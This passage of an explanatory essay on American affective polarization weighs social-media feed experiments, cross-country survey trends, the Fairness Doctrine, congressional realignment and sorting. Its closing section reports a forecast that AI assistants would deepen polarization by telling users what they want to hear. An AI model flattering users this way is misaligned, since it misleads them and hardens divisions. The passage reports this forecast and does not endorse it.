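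This is direct evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile. Participants could not easily tell what was happening because, as one of the researchers told Northeastern University, the extension reordered posts without removing any. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Its confidence intervals run from just above zero to more than 4 points in each direction, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the change lasted.

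### How both results from X can be right

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's own algorithm with a chronological feed, while Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts. Such posts can make users more hostile even if the algorithm doesn't, provided the two feeds contain similar amounts of them.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues classified about a third of political posts, or 10.6% of all posts in the feed, as hostile. Gauthier and colleagues found that political posts were about 4 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed. If a third of those extra posts were hostile, the algorithm would have raised the hostile share of the feed by about 1.3 percentage points.

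The reranking results give a rough idea of how much that would matter. Pushing hostile posts down removed nearly 10% of the feed and changed warmth by about 2 points, which suggests that a change of 1.3% would have an effect of 0.3 points. Moving them up added only about 2.5% of the feed and also changed warmth by about 2 points, which suggests an effect of about 1 point for the same 1.3% change. Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed either effect. This calculation assumes that the algorithm's extra political posts were no more hostile than the rest, which neither study establishes, but it shows that the results need not conflict.

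Other differences could matter too. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds already contained a fair amount of politics, so their participants had more to react to. They also measured warmth towards the other party after one week, while Gauthier and colleagues waited seven weeks, when an initial reaction might have faded.

Stray and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such effects last. They used a similar browser extension to assign 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added articles from reliable news outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the five alternatives reduced the thermometer gap by 1.5 points, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler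 towards their own. The alternatives had no significant effect on empathy towards opponents or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing the whole feed might do more. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out were different. Adding good journalism to a feed can reduce hostility that the feed did nothing to create, so the 1.5 points is not an estimate of how much ordinary algorithms polarize people.

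Even if the 1.5-point estimate is accurate, it is about 8% of the 19-point rise in Tyler and Iyengar's corrected figures, so direct effects of this size can't account for most of the trend.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think experiments like these are the wrong tool for measuring what social media does to a society. They ask readers to imagine engineers who don't know what causes blackouts and test whether high demand does by raising it at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on, so the engineers conclude that high demand is harmless. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations, and they again find no difference between the groups.

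Feeds could have a similar problem, because a person with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, and the friends found much of it through the algorithm. Guess and colleagues acknowledge this problem, according to Iyer. The algorithm may also change what people write. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and others, who found that incivility among American politicians on Twitter rose by 23% and attributed this partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't detect such a change in what people write.

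To avoid the problem, researchers would have to randomize whole networks, so that a participant's friends and family all had the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done so.

This argument could be used to defend almost any claim. If a null result doesn't count against the theory that algorithms polarized the country, because the real effect is on society, it is hard to see what would. Indirect effects could also increase or reduce polarization, so we can't conclude that they are harmful just because experiments miss them.

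Their solution is to combine experiments with observational studies and with models that make specific predictions. Their example is Community Notes, which lets Twitter users add corrections to misleading posts. A model of how posts spread predicted that the notes would do little to reduce exposure to misinformation, because popular posts reach most of their audience before a note appears. Later observations confirmed this. A claim about a whole society is testable if it specifies a mechanism, as this one did. For instance, researchers could check whether politicians became more hostile after platforms began rewarding hostility, and whether those who got the most approval changed the most.

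Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is roughly 3 or 4 points on the thermometer, or about a fifth of the corrected rise. Their experiment removed only a third of like-minded content, and only for three months, so Facebook's total effect could be larger. But anyone who blames feed algorithms for most of the trend has to argue that most of their effect is indirect, took years to build up, or happened when people first joined.

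If either of the last two possibilities is right, removing the algorithm won't do much to reduce polarization now, because its effects persist after it is gone. The results from Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues are more encouraging for reformers, since they suggest that a better feed can reduce some hostility. Reformers would still need to show that the effect grows when everyone's feed changes, and no experiment has tested that.

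## Twelve democracies compared

Comparing countries can capture society-wide effects that experiments on individuals miss. It also helps test popular explanations, because a cause that every country shares cannot by itself explain a trend that only some show.

Boxell and colleagues set out this logic formally in a June 2020 draft of their study of affective polarization across countries. They assume that average polarization in country *c* and year *t* is:

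polarization(*c*, *t*) = α(*c*) + β × *x*(*c*, *t*)

Here *x* is the supposed cause (such as the share of households with internet access), β is its effect, and α is a constant for each country that covers its permanent differences from the others. If β is positive, polarization should rise wherever *x* rises, and faster where *x* rises faster. Internet access rose in every country studied, so the internet fails this test if polarization fell in any of them.

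The test is not decisive, because several causes can operate at once. Suppose the internet adds 2 points per decade to the thermometer gap everywhere, while other causes add 3.6 points in the United States and subtract 5.7 in Germany. The totals, 5.6 and −3.7, are the real trends, but the breakdown is invented. The internet would then cause more than a third of the American rise even though German polarization fell, but it would explain none of the 9.3-point difference between the countries.

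The internet could also affect some countries more than others, for instance those with only two parties. Boxell and colleagues accept that their model is too simple to rule this out, but they think anyone who argues this should specify what makes the countries different.

### What 149 surveys show

The published study combines 149 surveys, a few from the late 1960s, covering twelve wealthy democracies. Some surveys asked how much people liked each party, and others asked how warmly they felt towards it. The answer scales had between 5 and 201 points, so Boxell and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

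Most of these countries have more than two parties, so a person's score is their rating of their own party minus a weighted average of their ratings of the others. Each party's weight is its share of partisans. Suppose a Danish voter gives her own party 80, a party with 30% of partisans 50, and a party with 10% of partisans 20. Her average for the others is (30 × 50 + 10 × 20) ÷ 40 = 42.5, and her score is 37.5.

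The table gives the trends in points per decade, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The German figures are for West Germany.

| Country | Surveys | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 5.6 (3.7 to 7.5) | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 6 | 5.1 (−2.4 to 12.6) | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 6 | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.3) | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 12 | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) | 1.7 | 3.4 |
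| Canada | 11 | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.8) | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 10 | 1.4 (−1.8 to 4.6) | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | 6 | −0.3 (−7.3 to 6.7) | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | 10 | −0.5 (−2.8 to 1.7) | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | 9 | −1.1 (−7.8 to 5.6) | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | 10 | −1.5 (−3.4 to 0.5) | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | 10 | −3.0 (−5.8 to −0.2) | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 42 | −3.7 (−4.3 to −3.1) | −4.6 | −2.4 |

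Over the whole period, polarization rose in six countries and fell in six. Only the rises in the United States and Denmark and the falls in Sweden and Germany are statistically distinguishable from zero. The trends are straight-line summaries of series that moved up and down a lot.

### How secure is America's first place?

The American rise is the largest, but Switzerland's is nearly as large and is estimated so imprecisely that it could easily be equal or larger. The ranking also depends on some technical choices. The next table shows how four of the trends change when Boxell and colleagues vary one choice at a time.

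| Points per decade | United States | Switzerland | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Only the two largest parties | 5.6 | 4.4 | −3.3 | 23.0 |
| Including people who name a party only when asked twice | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Treating the highest-rated party as a person's own | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Rounding all answers to a five-point scale | 5.3 | 5.7 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

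Japan's figure of 23 points comes from only three surveys and means very little. The Swiss figures matter more, because Switzerland ties with the United States in one version and overtakes it in another. The estimated trend also depends on how the question is worded. In five American election years, the ANES asked people both how warm they felt towards each party and how much they liked it. The warmth question gives a trend of 6.4 points per decade, and the liking question gives 5.2.

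Tyler and Iyengar's correction for the move to online interviews reduces the American rise by about 30%. The same proportional reduction here would lower the American trend to about 3.9 points per decade, below the Swiss estimate. Other countries may also have changed their survey methods, so this doesn't show that Switzerland ranks first, but small differences at the top of the ranking aren't reliable.

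The United States stands out more clearly for growing hostility towards the other party. Americans' ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points per decade, the fastest decline among the twelve countries. In Switzerland, ratings of other parties fell by 2.2 points per decade, and more than half of the widening gap came from people growing fonder of their own party. In Germany and Sweden, people became warmer towards other parties.

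### What went with the trends

Boxell and colleagues then looked for factors that grew fastest in the countries that polarized fastest. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the countries on two trends. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

With so few countries, fairly large correlations occur by chance. If two trends are unrelated, the rank correlation among *n* countries has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1). About 95% of chance results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so to stand out among twelve countries a correlation must exceed roughly:

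1.96 ÷ √11 ≈ 0.59

Several factors lack data for one or two countries, so their correlations must meet a higher threshold. The correlations below come from the 2021 version of the study, and the last column applies the formula to each.

| Factor | Countries | Rank correlation | p-value | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite polarization | 10 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.65 |
| Nonwhite share of the population | 11 | 0.61 | 0.052 | 0.62 |
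| Number of private 24-hour news channels | 11 | 0.38 | 0.251 | 0.62 |
| Partisan sorting | 12 | 0.13 | 0.683 | 0.59 |
| Share of people getting news online | 11 | −0.26 | 0.450 | 0.62 |
| Income inequality | 12 | −0.46 | 0.140 | 0.59 |

Only elite polarization passes the test. This fits the idea that voters become more hostile when parties move apart, although politicians may also be responding to hostile voters.

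Even this result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.011 would normally be, because the 2021 version tested twelve factors. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 1 − 0.989¹², or about 12%. The elite polarization data also omit Switzerland, where the thermometer gap grew almost as fast as in the United States. If Swiss parties had moved apart less than those in any other country, adding Switzerland would cut the correlation to about 0.4, well below the required size. This worst case is unlikely, given the growth of the nationalist Swiss People's Party since the 1990s.

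The result for the nonwhite share could mean that growing racial diversity contributes to hostility, for instance where people of different races support different parties. But countries define race differently, as Boxell and colleagues warn, and the foreign-born share shows no such relationship.

The failures are also weak evidence. News channels had a correlation of 0.38, which would be statistically significant with about 28 countries. The measure is also crude, because it counts a channel with balanced coverage the same as Fox News. The cross-country data therefore leave open whether partisan television contributed to the rise in American polarization.

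### The turn after 2000

Over the long run, polarization fell in half of the twelve countries, but most of those declines happened before 2000, when few people used the internet, so they count less against the internet as an explanation. After 2000, polarization rose in every country except Britain and Germany. The trend was more upward after 2000 than before it in every country except Switzerland.

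By a rough calculation, a cause that affected all twelve countries equally could account for a little over half of the acceleration in American polarization. In the other eleven countries, polarization fell by an average of 1.3 points per decade before 2000 and rose by an average of 2.3 points per decade afterwards, a change of about 3.6 points. The American trend accelerated by 6.5 points, and the difference would need a cause that was stronger in the United States.

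This calculation uses little data. France has only two surveys before 2000, and Switzerland has three before and three after. After 2000, only the American rise and the German decline differ significantly from zero. These countries also all went through the 2008 financial crisis, so the internet is only one possible shared cause.

Boxell and colleagues tried to test the internet's role after 2000 by checking whether polarization rose fastest in the countries where internet access grew fastest. It did not, and the rank correlation was −0.08. But access grew at similar rates in all twelve countries, by roughly 4 percentage points a year over the whole study period. If each new user raised polarization by the same amount, the internet would have raised it almost equally everywhere, and other factors would determine which countries polarized fastest. The correlation is therefore good evidence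 that the internet doesn't explain the differences between countries, but very weak evidence about its effect on polarization across all twelve.

The 2020 draft covered nine countries and 116 surveys. According to its abstract, the results were more consistent with causes distinctive to the United States, such as changing party composition, growing racial divisions and partisan cable news, than with widespread ones such as the internet and inequality. The published version's abstract contains no such conclusion, only a statement that the study relates trends in polarization to trends in possible explanations.

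The estimates changed a good deal between the draft and the published version. Canada's rise fell from 3.9 points per decade to 1.5 when the number of Canadian surveys increased from 8 to 11. The draft argued that digital media could not explain rapid polarization in the United States and Canada during the 1990s, but the published figures show no overall rise in Canada before 2000. The argument still holds for the United States, because the thermometer gap there was growing before most people were online.

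### Broadcasting rules in other countries

If repealing the Fairness Doctrine polarized the United States, countries that kept similar rules should have polarized less. The 2020 draft mentions a roughly similar pattern in funding. The five countries where polarization fell all spent more per person on public broadcasting than three of the four countries where it rose. If funding were unrelated to polarization, chance would separate those eight countries this way one time in 56. But the comparison leaves out the fourth country, and researchers who look at enough characteristics will find some that separate two small groups. The published version drops the comparison and adds Denmark, which has well-funded public broadcasters and became more polarized.

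The evidence on regulation, as distinct from funding, is mixed. Britain best fits the theory that media deregulation polarizes the public. British law requires every licensed broadcaster, including cable and satellite channels, to cover political controversies with due impartiality, and polarization there fell slightly. But the estimate is so imprecise that polarization could actually have risen substantially.

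GB News, an opinion-led channel launched in June 2021, might eventually provide a better test. It began under the same impartiality rules as its competitors, though critics think the regulator, Ofcom, has applied them too loosely. All nine British surveys in the study predate the launch, so they can't show its effect. A later rise in hostility would also be hard to attribute to one channel, because Britain had just been through years of conflict over Brexit and then the pandemic.

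Germany is harder to reconcile with the view that commercial broadcasting in general polarizes the public. West Germany had only public television until private channels launched in 1984. Polarization nevertheless fell by 4.6 points per decade between 1977 and 2000, an estimate based on 24 surveys. Private television did not bring a German equivalent of Fox News, and German law still requires broadcasters to reflect a range of opinion. Opening the market to commercial channels evidently does not have to make people more hostile, at least under such rules.

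New Zealand opened its broadcasting market in 1989, two years after the United States repealed the Fairness Doctrine. The government turned the state television company into a commercial business and let private competitors in. But New Zealand kept its counterpart to the Fairness Doctrine, a legal requirement to present significant points of view on controversial issues. The surveys begin in 1990, so they can't be used to compare polarization before and after the change. The estimated trend over the following decade was downward, but four surveys are too few to support a firm conclusion.

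Canada also kept a balance requirement, yet its polarization rose by 4.7 points per decade after 2000. That may be partly because Canadians can watch American news, which would make Canada a poor example of a country without partisan television. Its party system also changed when two right-wing parties merged in 2003. When Boxell and colleagues consider only surveys with the same two leading parties, the trend becomes negative.

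Unlike the United States in 1987, none of these four countries dropped a general balance rule without putting something similar in its place. Evidence from Canada and New Zealand suggests that polarization sometimes rises while such a rule is in force, but none of the four can show what happens when a country repeals one. The only example of that among the five is the United States, where cable television, the internet and changes in the parties followed within a few years.

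### Other rankings

Other datasets mostly confirm that American polarization has grown unusually fast. Gidron, Adams and Horne (2020), in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective*, compared the United States with 19 other Western publics. They found that dislike of opposing parties had increased faster in the United States since the mid-1990s than in most of the others. They did not find the American *level* of polarization extreme, which is compatible with fast growth because it could have started low.

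Which causes look plausible also depends on whether we compare levels of polarization or trends. Gidron and colleagues found more intense polarization where unemployment and inequality were high, while Boxell and colleagues found that countries where inequality grew faster tended, if anything, to polarize less. These results are compatible because inequality may be associated with lasting differences between countries without explaining recent changes within them.

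*Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) makes a similar distinction across more countries. It describes the American increase as the largest of the past 40 years, but notes that changes over time are typically smaller than the differences between countries. Among 53 countries with estimates, examples of high affective polarization include Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya, while examples of low polarization include the Netherlands, Belgium, Japan and the Philippines. Many countries, including authoritarian ones, have no estimates, so the United States' world ranking is unknown.

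Garzia, Ferreira Da Silva and Maye (2023), in *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective*, followed 18 democracies over six decades. They found growing polarization among partisans in a number of countries but no general trend across established democracies. They also confirmed the American rise using the whole electorate instead of only people who identify with a party. This matters because if moderate partisans stop identifying with a party, the remaining ones are more hostile on average even though nobody's feelings have changed.

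A later study, *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025), suggests that the thermometer gap may hide a change that many countries share. It used surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022, in a partly different set of twelve countries. It measured "love" as how far people rated their own party above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale, and "hate" as how far they rated other parties below it. Someone who gives their own party 8 and the others 3 has a gap of 5, with 3 points of love and 2 of hate. If those ratings fall to 7 and 2, the gap is still 5, but hate now exceeds love by 3 points to 2.

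The balance shifted towards hate in ten of the twelve countries, and the shift was statistically significant in six. Ratings of other parties fell in nine countries, significantly in seven. Growing dislike of opponents is therefore not peculiar to the United States, which makes a shared cause more plausible than the thermometer gap alone would suggest. Even so, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva also describe the growth of the American gap as unparalleled, and think most other publics may be no more polarized than before.

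The two twelve-country studies disagree about Germany. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva found that German ratings of other parties fell significantly, while Boxell and colleagues found that they rose by 2 points per decade. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva treat the party a person rates highest as that person's own, but their results were much the same when they used party identification, so the choice of surveys is a likelier reason for the disagreement. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva used election studies, while Boxell and colleagues had roughly annual surveys of West Germans. Germany is one of the best-measured countries in either study, so this disagreement is a reason for caution about the other countries.

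Larger datasets can't yet resolve these disputes. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 155 countries, but it measures the spread of opinions on issues at a single point in time, so it doesn't measure hostility or show whether polarization is rising.

*Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff 2025) does estimate trends, for 92 countries over 49 years, using about 3.5 million survey responses. Its definition of affective polarization also includes how closely members of each party agree in their feelings, so its estimates can rise when that agreement grows, even if the average gap stays the same. A statistical model fills in the years without surveys, which makes small movements unreliable.

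In his American estimates, affective polarization rises steadily through Ronald Reagan's presidency, from 1981 to 1989. The Fairness Doctrine was in force for most of that period, Limbaugh went national only in its final year, and Fox News did not launch until several years later.

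## Party realignment and polarized politicians as rival explanations

The parties in Congress were also moving apart before 1987. If politicians diverged first and voters followed, we can explain the start of polarization without the media, although the media could still have made it worse.

### When the parties in Congress diverged

Political scientists usually measure this divergence with DW-NOMINATE scores, which place each member of Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The method uses only recorded votes, and members who often vote together get similar scores. In *Polarization in Congress*, Lewis (2026) calculates the party gap by subtracting the average Democratic score from the average Republican score. The table uses House averages compiled by Brookings (2024).

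| Congress starting in | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Share of the 1977–2015 rise completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | −0.292 | 0.194 | 0.486 | 0% |
| 1987 | −0.299 | 0.315 | 0.614 | 22% |
| 1991 | −0.302 | 0.357 | 0.659 | 29% |
| 1995 | −0.339 | 0.472 | 0.811 | 55% |
| 2015 | −0.384 | 0.693 | 1.077 | 100% |

Neither the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine nor Fox News can have started the rise in polarization in Congress. About a fifth of the rise had occurred by the 1987 Congress, which voters elected before the FCC repealed the doctrine, and more than half by the 1995 Congress, which they elected before Fox News existed.

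The timing fits better with the idea that talk radio sped up polarization. The gap grew by about 0.013 a year from 1977 to 1987, 0.025 a year from 1987 to 1995, and 0.013 a year after that. Most of the faster growth came with the elections of 1992 and 1994, when Limbaugh's audience was growing quickly. But states had also just redrawn their congressional districts, and Republicans were winning many new seats in the South.

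Republicans account for about 84% of the widening since 1977. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) uses a later version of the scores and finds a smaller increase, but also finds that Republicans moved much further than Democrats.

The scores measure votes, which can differ from beliefs. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, estimate that party discipline accounted for about 65% of the polarization in roll-call voting in 2018. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) reports that majorities of the two parties opposed each other on a record 85.3% of votes in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. Members' beliefs are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so these records may partly reflect party discipline. But voters see how politicians vote, so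 discipline could polarize the public even if the politicians privately agree.

Over a longer period, the low polarization of the mid-twentieth century looks like the exception. Chatfield, Jenkins and Stewart (2021) show in *Polarization Lost* that the gap between the parties in Congress was large between 1890 and 1910, fell steeply in the 1920s and early 1930s, and then stayed low for decades. Congress was highly polarized before broadcasting existed and became less so as radio spread. This doesn't rule out every media explanation, since many newspapers of the late nineteenth century were openly partisan.

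### How the Democrats lost the white South

The low polarization of the mid-century depended on a Democratic Party that contained both northern liberals and southern segregationists. From the late 1930s to the mid-1980s, southern Democrats often voted with Republicans in what political scientists call the Conservative Coalition. The gap between the parties tended to be smaller when this coalition appeared more often (the correlation in the House was −0.79). Chatfield and colleagues point out that much of the era's apparent moderation consisted of blocking or limiting civil rights and labour laws.

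The coalition lost its base when white Southerners left the Democrats. In *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?*, Kuziemko and Washington (2018) tested whether they left because of race or economic growth. They used a Gallup question, asked since 1958, about whether people would vote for a well-qualified Black presidential candidate from their own party. They grouped white respondents by their answers and compared Southerners with the others before and after 1963.

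Between 1958 and 1980, the share of white Southerners who called themselves Democrats fell by 17 percentage points relative to other whites. A 19-point fall among those who would not vote for a Black candidate explains the whole decline. The turning point was the spring of 1963, when President Kennedy proposed to ban segregation in places such as shops and restaurants. His approval among white Southerners dropped 35 points between early April and late June but stayed flat among whites elsewhere.

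Kuziemko and Washington found that income explained almost none of the shift, even though Southern incomes rose from 60% of the national average in 1940 to 89% in 1980. This is evidence against the rival economic account, in which Southerners lost interest in redistribution as they grew richer. But Kuziemko and Washington accept that racial and economic motives are hard to separate completely, because many whites saw redistribution itself in racial terms.

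If the South's realignment explains polarization, the change should start in that region, over civil rights, decades before partisan cable television. Explanations based on talk radio or the internet give no reason to expect a break in 1963. News coverage mattered by informing voters of Kennedy's connection to civil rights. An extra newspaper article per day linking him to the issue was associated with a 7-point fall in his approval among white Southerners and a 1.6-point fall among other whites.

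The weak point of this explanation is timing, because white Southerners left the Democratic Party fastest in the 1960s but partisan hostility grew fastest after 2000. Incumbency partly explains the delay, since many southern Democrats in Congress kept their seats long after their voters began leaving the party. In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, and Pew Research Center finds that such overlap disappeared from the House only after 2002. Still, if we allow a delay of forty years, we could fit this explanation to almost any trend.

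The South's realignment also doesn't explain why Republicans elsewhere moved right. Pew's figures imply that the average score of House Republicans from outside the South rose from about 0.24 in 1971–72 to 0.46 in 2021–22, nearly as much as the average for the whole party. Southern colleagues may have influenced them to move right, but the realignment alone doesn't establish that.

### Sorting by ideology, race and religion

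Voters outside the South sorted too. Levendusky argues in *The Partisan Sort* that as politicians moved further apart, most voters responded by matching their party to their ideology, and that only a small minority became more extreme.

Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argues that this matching is enough to make people hostile. A conservative Democrat shares an identity with many Republicans, which makes it harder to see them as enemies, and people lose that shared identity when their party and ideology line up. To test this, Mason compared people in the ANES surveys with the same ideology, similar policy views and the same background. On a scale from 0 to 1, people whose party matched their ideology rated the two parties 0.26 apart on average, compared with 0.10 for people whose party did not match.

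These are still comparisons between people who sorted and people who didn't, and someone who already disliked Democrats had a good reason to leave the party. The national change in sorting was also modest. Mason estimates that moving from the least to the most sorted position raises the difference in ratings by 43% of its range, and average sorting rose by nearly 8% of its range between 1972 and 2004. If the full range of ratings is 100 points, the implied effect is:

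0.43 × 0.08 × 100 ≈ 3.4 points

The thermometer gap grew by very roughly 10 points between 1978 and 2004, so sorting would account for about a third of the increase, even if the whole association were causal.

Race and religion have also become more closely aligned with party, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* estimates that demographic sorting accounts for at most 2.5% of the rise in hostility since 1980, because such sorting hardly increased, while sorting by attitudes can explain 53% to 63%. Its measure of attitudes includes feelings about social groups, so race and religion could still matter through how people feel about racial and religious groups.

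*Partisan Affective Polarization* finds a smaller role for sorting. It attributes more of the trend to a widening difference between sorted and unsorted members of the same party and to a general change in feelings among both. If sorting causes hostility, the hostility should be concentrated among sorted partisans, whatever news they follow, so a rise among everyone else needs another cause.

Researchers also disagree about whether partisans dislike the other side's identity or its policies. Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, tried to separate the two and concluded that identity matters most and that policy positions serve largely as signals of party loyalty. Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is Affective Polarization Driven by Identity, Loyalty, or Substance?*, found that partisans care about policy agreement but found little convincing evidence that they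 care about identity for its own sake. If Orr and colleagues are right, some of the hostility is a response to the parties' policies actually growing further apart.

### Inequality and nationalization

Income inequality and the party gap in Congress both fell in the first half of the twentieth century and rose from the 1970s. If inequality drove polarization, the parties should have split most sharply over taxes and redistribution, and polarization should rise with inequality whatever media people use. But two trends that each fell once and rose once provide very little independent evidence, and across the twelve democracies polarization tended, if anything, to grow less where inequality grew more. Causation could also run the other way. Kuziemko and Washington suggest that the Democrats' loss of white Southerners over race weakened political support for redistribution just as inequality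 began to rise.

Nationalization means that voters increasingly judge local politicians by their national party. In 1971–72, House Democrats from the South had an average score of −0.144, compared with −0.388 for other Democrats. By 2021–22, the two averages were almost identical. A conservative in Alabama who disliked the national Democrats could once have liked the local Democrat, but now has little reason to. If this explanation is right, regional differences within each party should shrink, even in places where few people follow partisan media. But it overlaps with media explanations, because one plausible cause of nationalization is that national news replaced local news.

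### Do politicians lead or follow?

All these accounts leave open who influences whom. The correlation between elite polarization and hostility across countries fits influence in either direction.

*Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (Levendusky 2010) reports a 2007 experiment that tested whether politicians influence voters. Partisans gave their opinions on five obscure issues, such as who should employ air traffic controllers. Some first saw a chart showing members of Congress split into two distant camps, while others saw one in which the parties overlapped. Those who saw the divided parties were 4% to 5% more likely to take their own party's position strongly. Their answers on different issues were also more strongly correlated (0.36 compared with 0.29).

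Polarized politicians can make voters' opinions more consistent, though the effect in Levendusky's experiment was small. Real politicians repeat their positions for years, which could make their effect larger. Levendusky chose issues on which people had weak opinions and didn't measure hostility, so the experiment supports only part of the claim that politicians polarized the public.

Voters can also polarize politicians through primaries, even if the public as a whole has not moved. *Southern realignment, party sorting, and the polarization of American primary electorates, 1958–2012* (Hill and Tausanovitch, 2017) found that Americans' overall policy preferences changed little over that period, but primary voters' preferences became much more closely related to the party whose primary they voted in. Candidates seeking a nomination therefore face a more uniform electorate.

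A panel study that the Polarization Research Lab summarizes found that people's hostility preceded their perception that the parties were diverging. This is a further problem for the view that politicians polarize first and the public follows, because if people become hostile because they notice the parties diverging, the perception should come first.

Sorting also increases demand for partisan media. In Fiorina's imaginary electorate of 300, a channel that supports both conservative policies and the Republican Party suits 70 people before sorting and 100 afterwards. A media company could serve this larger market. Polarization may also shape how people use media online. Nordbrandt (2023), in *Affective polarization in the digital age*, followed the same Dutch people over time and found no support for the hypothesis that social media use made them more hostile. The results suggested that hostility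 influenced their later use of social media.

### Why there is no single percentage

Sorting and partisan media probably strengthen each other. In an unsorted country, a host who attacks liberals attacks many Republicans too, so the show does little to turn the parties against each other. In a sorted country, nearly every attack lands on the other party. Suppose the thermometer gap would take these values (all invented):

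| | No partisan media | Partisan media |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted parties | 27 | 29 |
| Sorted parties | 31 | 47 |

The country moves from the top left to the bottom right, so the gap rises by 20 points. There are two ways to calculate how much of this rise partisan media caused. Adding partisan media to the unsorted country raises the gap by 2 points, or 10% of the rise. Removing it from the sorted country lowers the gap by 16 points, or 80%. For sorting, the same two calculations give 20% and 90%.

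Media alone adds 2 points, sorting alone adds 4, and the other 14 appear only when both are present. Any rule for dividing those 14 points is a convention. Splitting them equally attributes 45% of the rise to media and 55% to sorting, but we can't use those shares to predict what would happen if one cause disappeared. Removing the media effect would reduce the gap by 16 points and removing sorting would reduce it by 18, because either change would also eliminate the 14 points that require both. Reformers who added the two reductions together would count those 14 points twice, and could promise to cut 34 points from a rise of 20.

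Sorting's share of the rise in partisan hostility is hard to estimate. If more people are sorted and each sorted person also becomes more hostile, part of the rise depends on both changes and can't be attributed to either alone. It is better to ask a narrower question with a definite answer, such as how much hostility would fall if partisan channels closed today and the parties stayed as they are.

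### Origin, amplifier or symptom

A medium is the origin of polarization if the rise would not have begun without it. It is an amplifier if it adds to a rise that something else started, and a symptom if it grows because people are polarized but does not polarize them further. An amplifier can have a larger effect than the origin. In the example above, if sorting came first, it would add 4 points and partisan media would then add 16.

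Talk radio, Fox News and social media all came too late to have started the American trend. Partisan television is still more than a symptom of polarization. Fox's position in the channel lineup changed how people voted, including in the primaries that choose candidates, and paying Fox viewers to watch CNN moderated their attitudes. There is a stronger case that social media is mostly a symptom, but the experiment that moved hostile posts up and down X feeds shows that some of its content affects people.

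If partisan media amplifies divisions between the parties, its effects should be larger when the parties are further apart. Ash and colleagues' estimates fit this prediction, since Fox's channel position had little effect on the presidential vote in 2000 and a clear effect by 2016. But Fox also gained viewers and moved to the right after 2000, which could have produced the same pattern even if the parties had not moved further apart.

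## The forecast that AI assistants will moderate opinion, and the opposite forecast

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and carry out tasks. In early 2026 several writers forecast that assistants would undo some of the polarization that people blame on social media, because they give everyone similar and mostly accurate answers. Others forecast that assistants would worsen polarization by telling users what they want to hear.

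### The case for moderation

The optimistic forecast builds on a distinction in the journalist Dylan Matthews's *Pro-social media*. Diverging media, such as the printing press and social media, give people more varied accounts of the world, so their views of reality drift apart. Converging media bring those views together. The main example is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts, and the networks had little reason to differ because they competed for the same mass audience.

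Matthews thinks assistants are a converging medium too. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Renee Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis, had tried to run people over. Users on X asked Grok, the assistant from Musk's company, to check the video, and its answer contradicted him. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews argues that assistants converge because companies train them on much the same text, and because a model behaves much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context.

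Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests on X asking Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a claim. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but this result came from Grok's developer interface, not the version that replies on X.

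In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that opinion would converge on the views of experts. Social media moved influence from experts to the public, on this account, and assistants move it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his description of them as "a technocratising force". Williams gives two main reasons:

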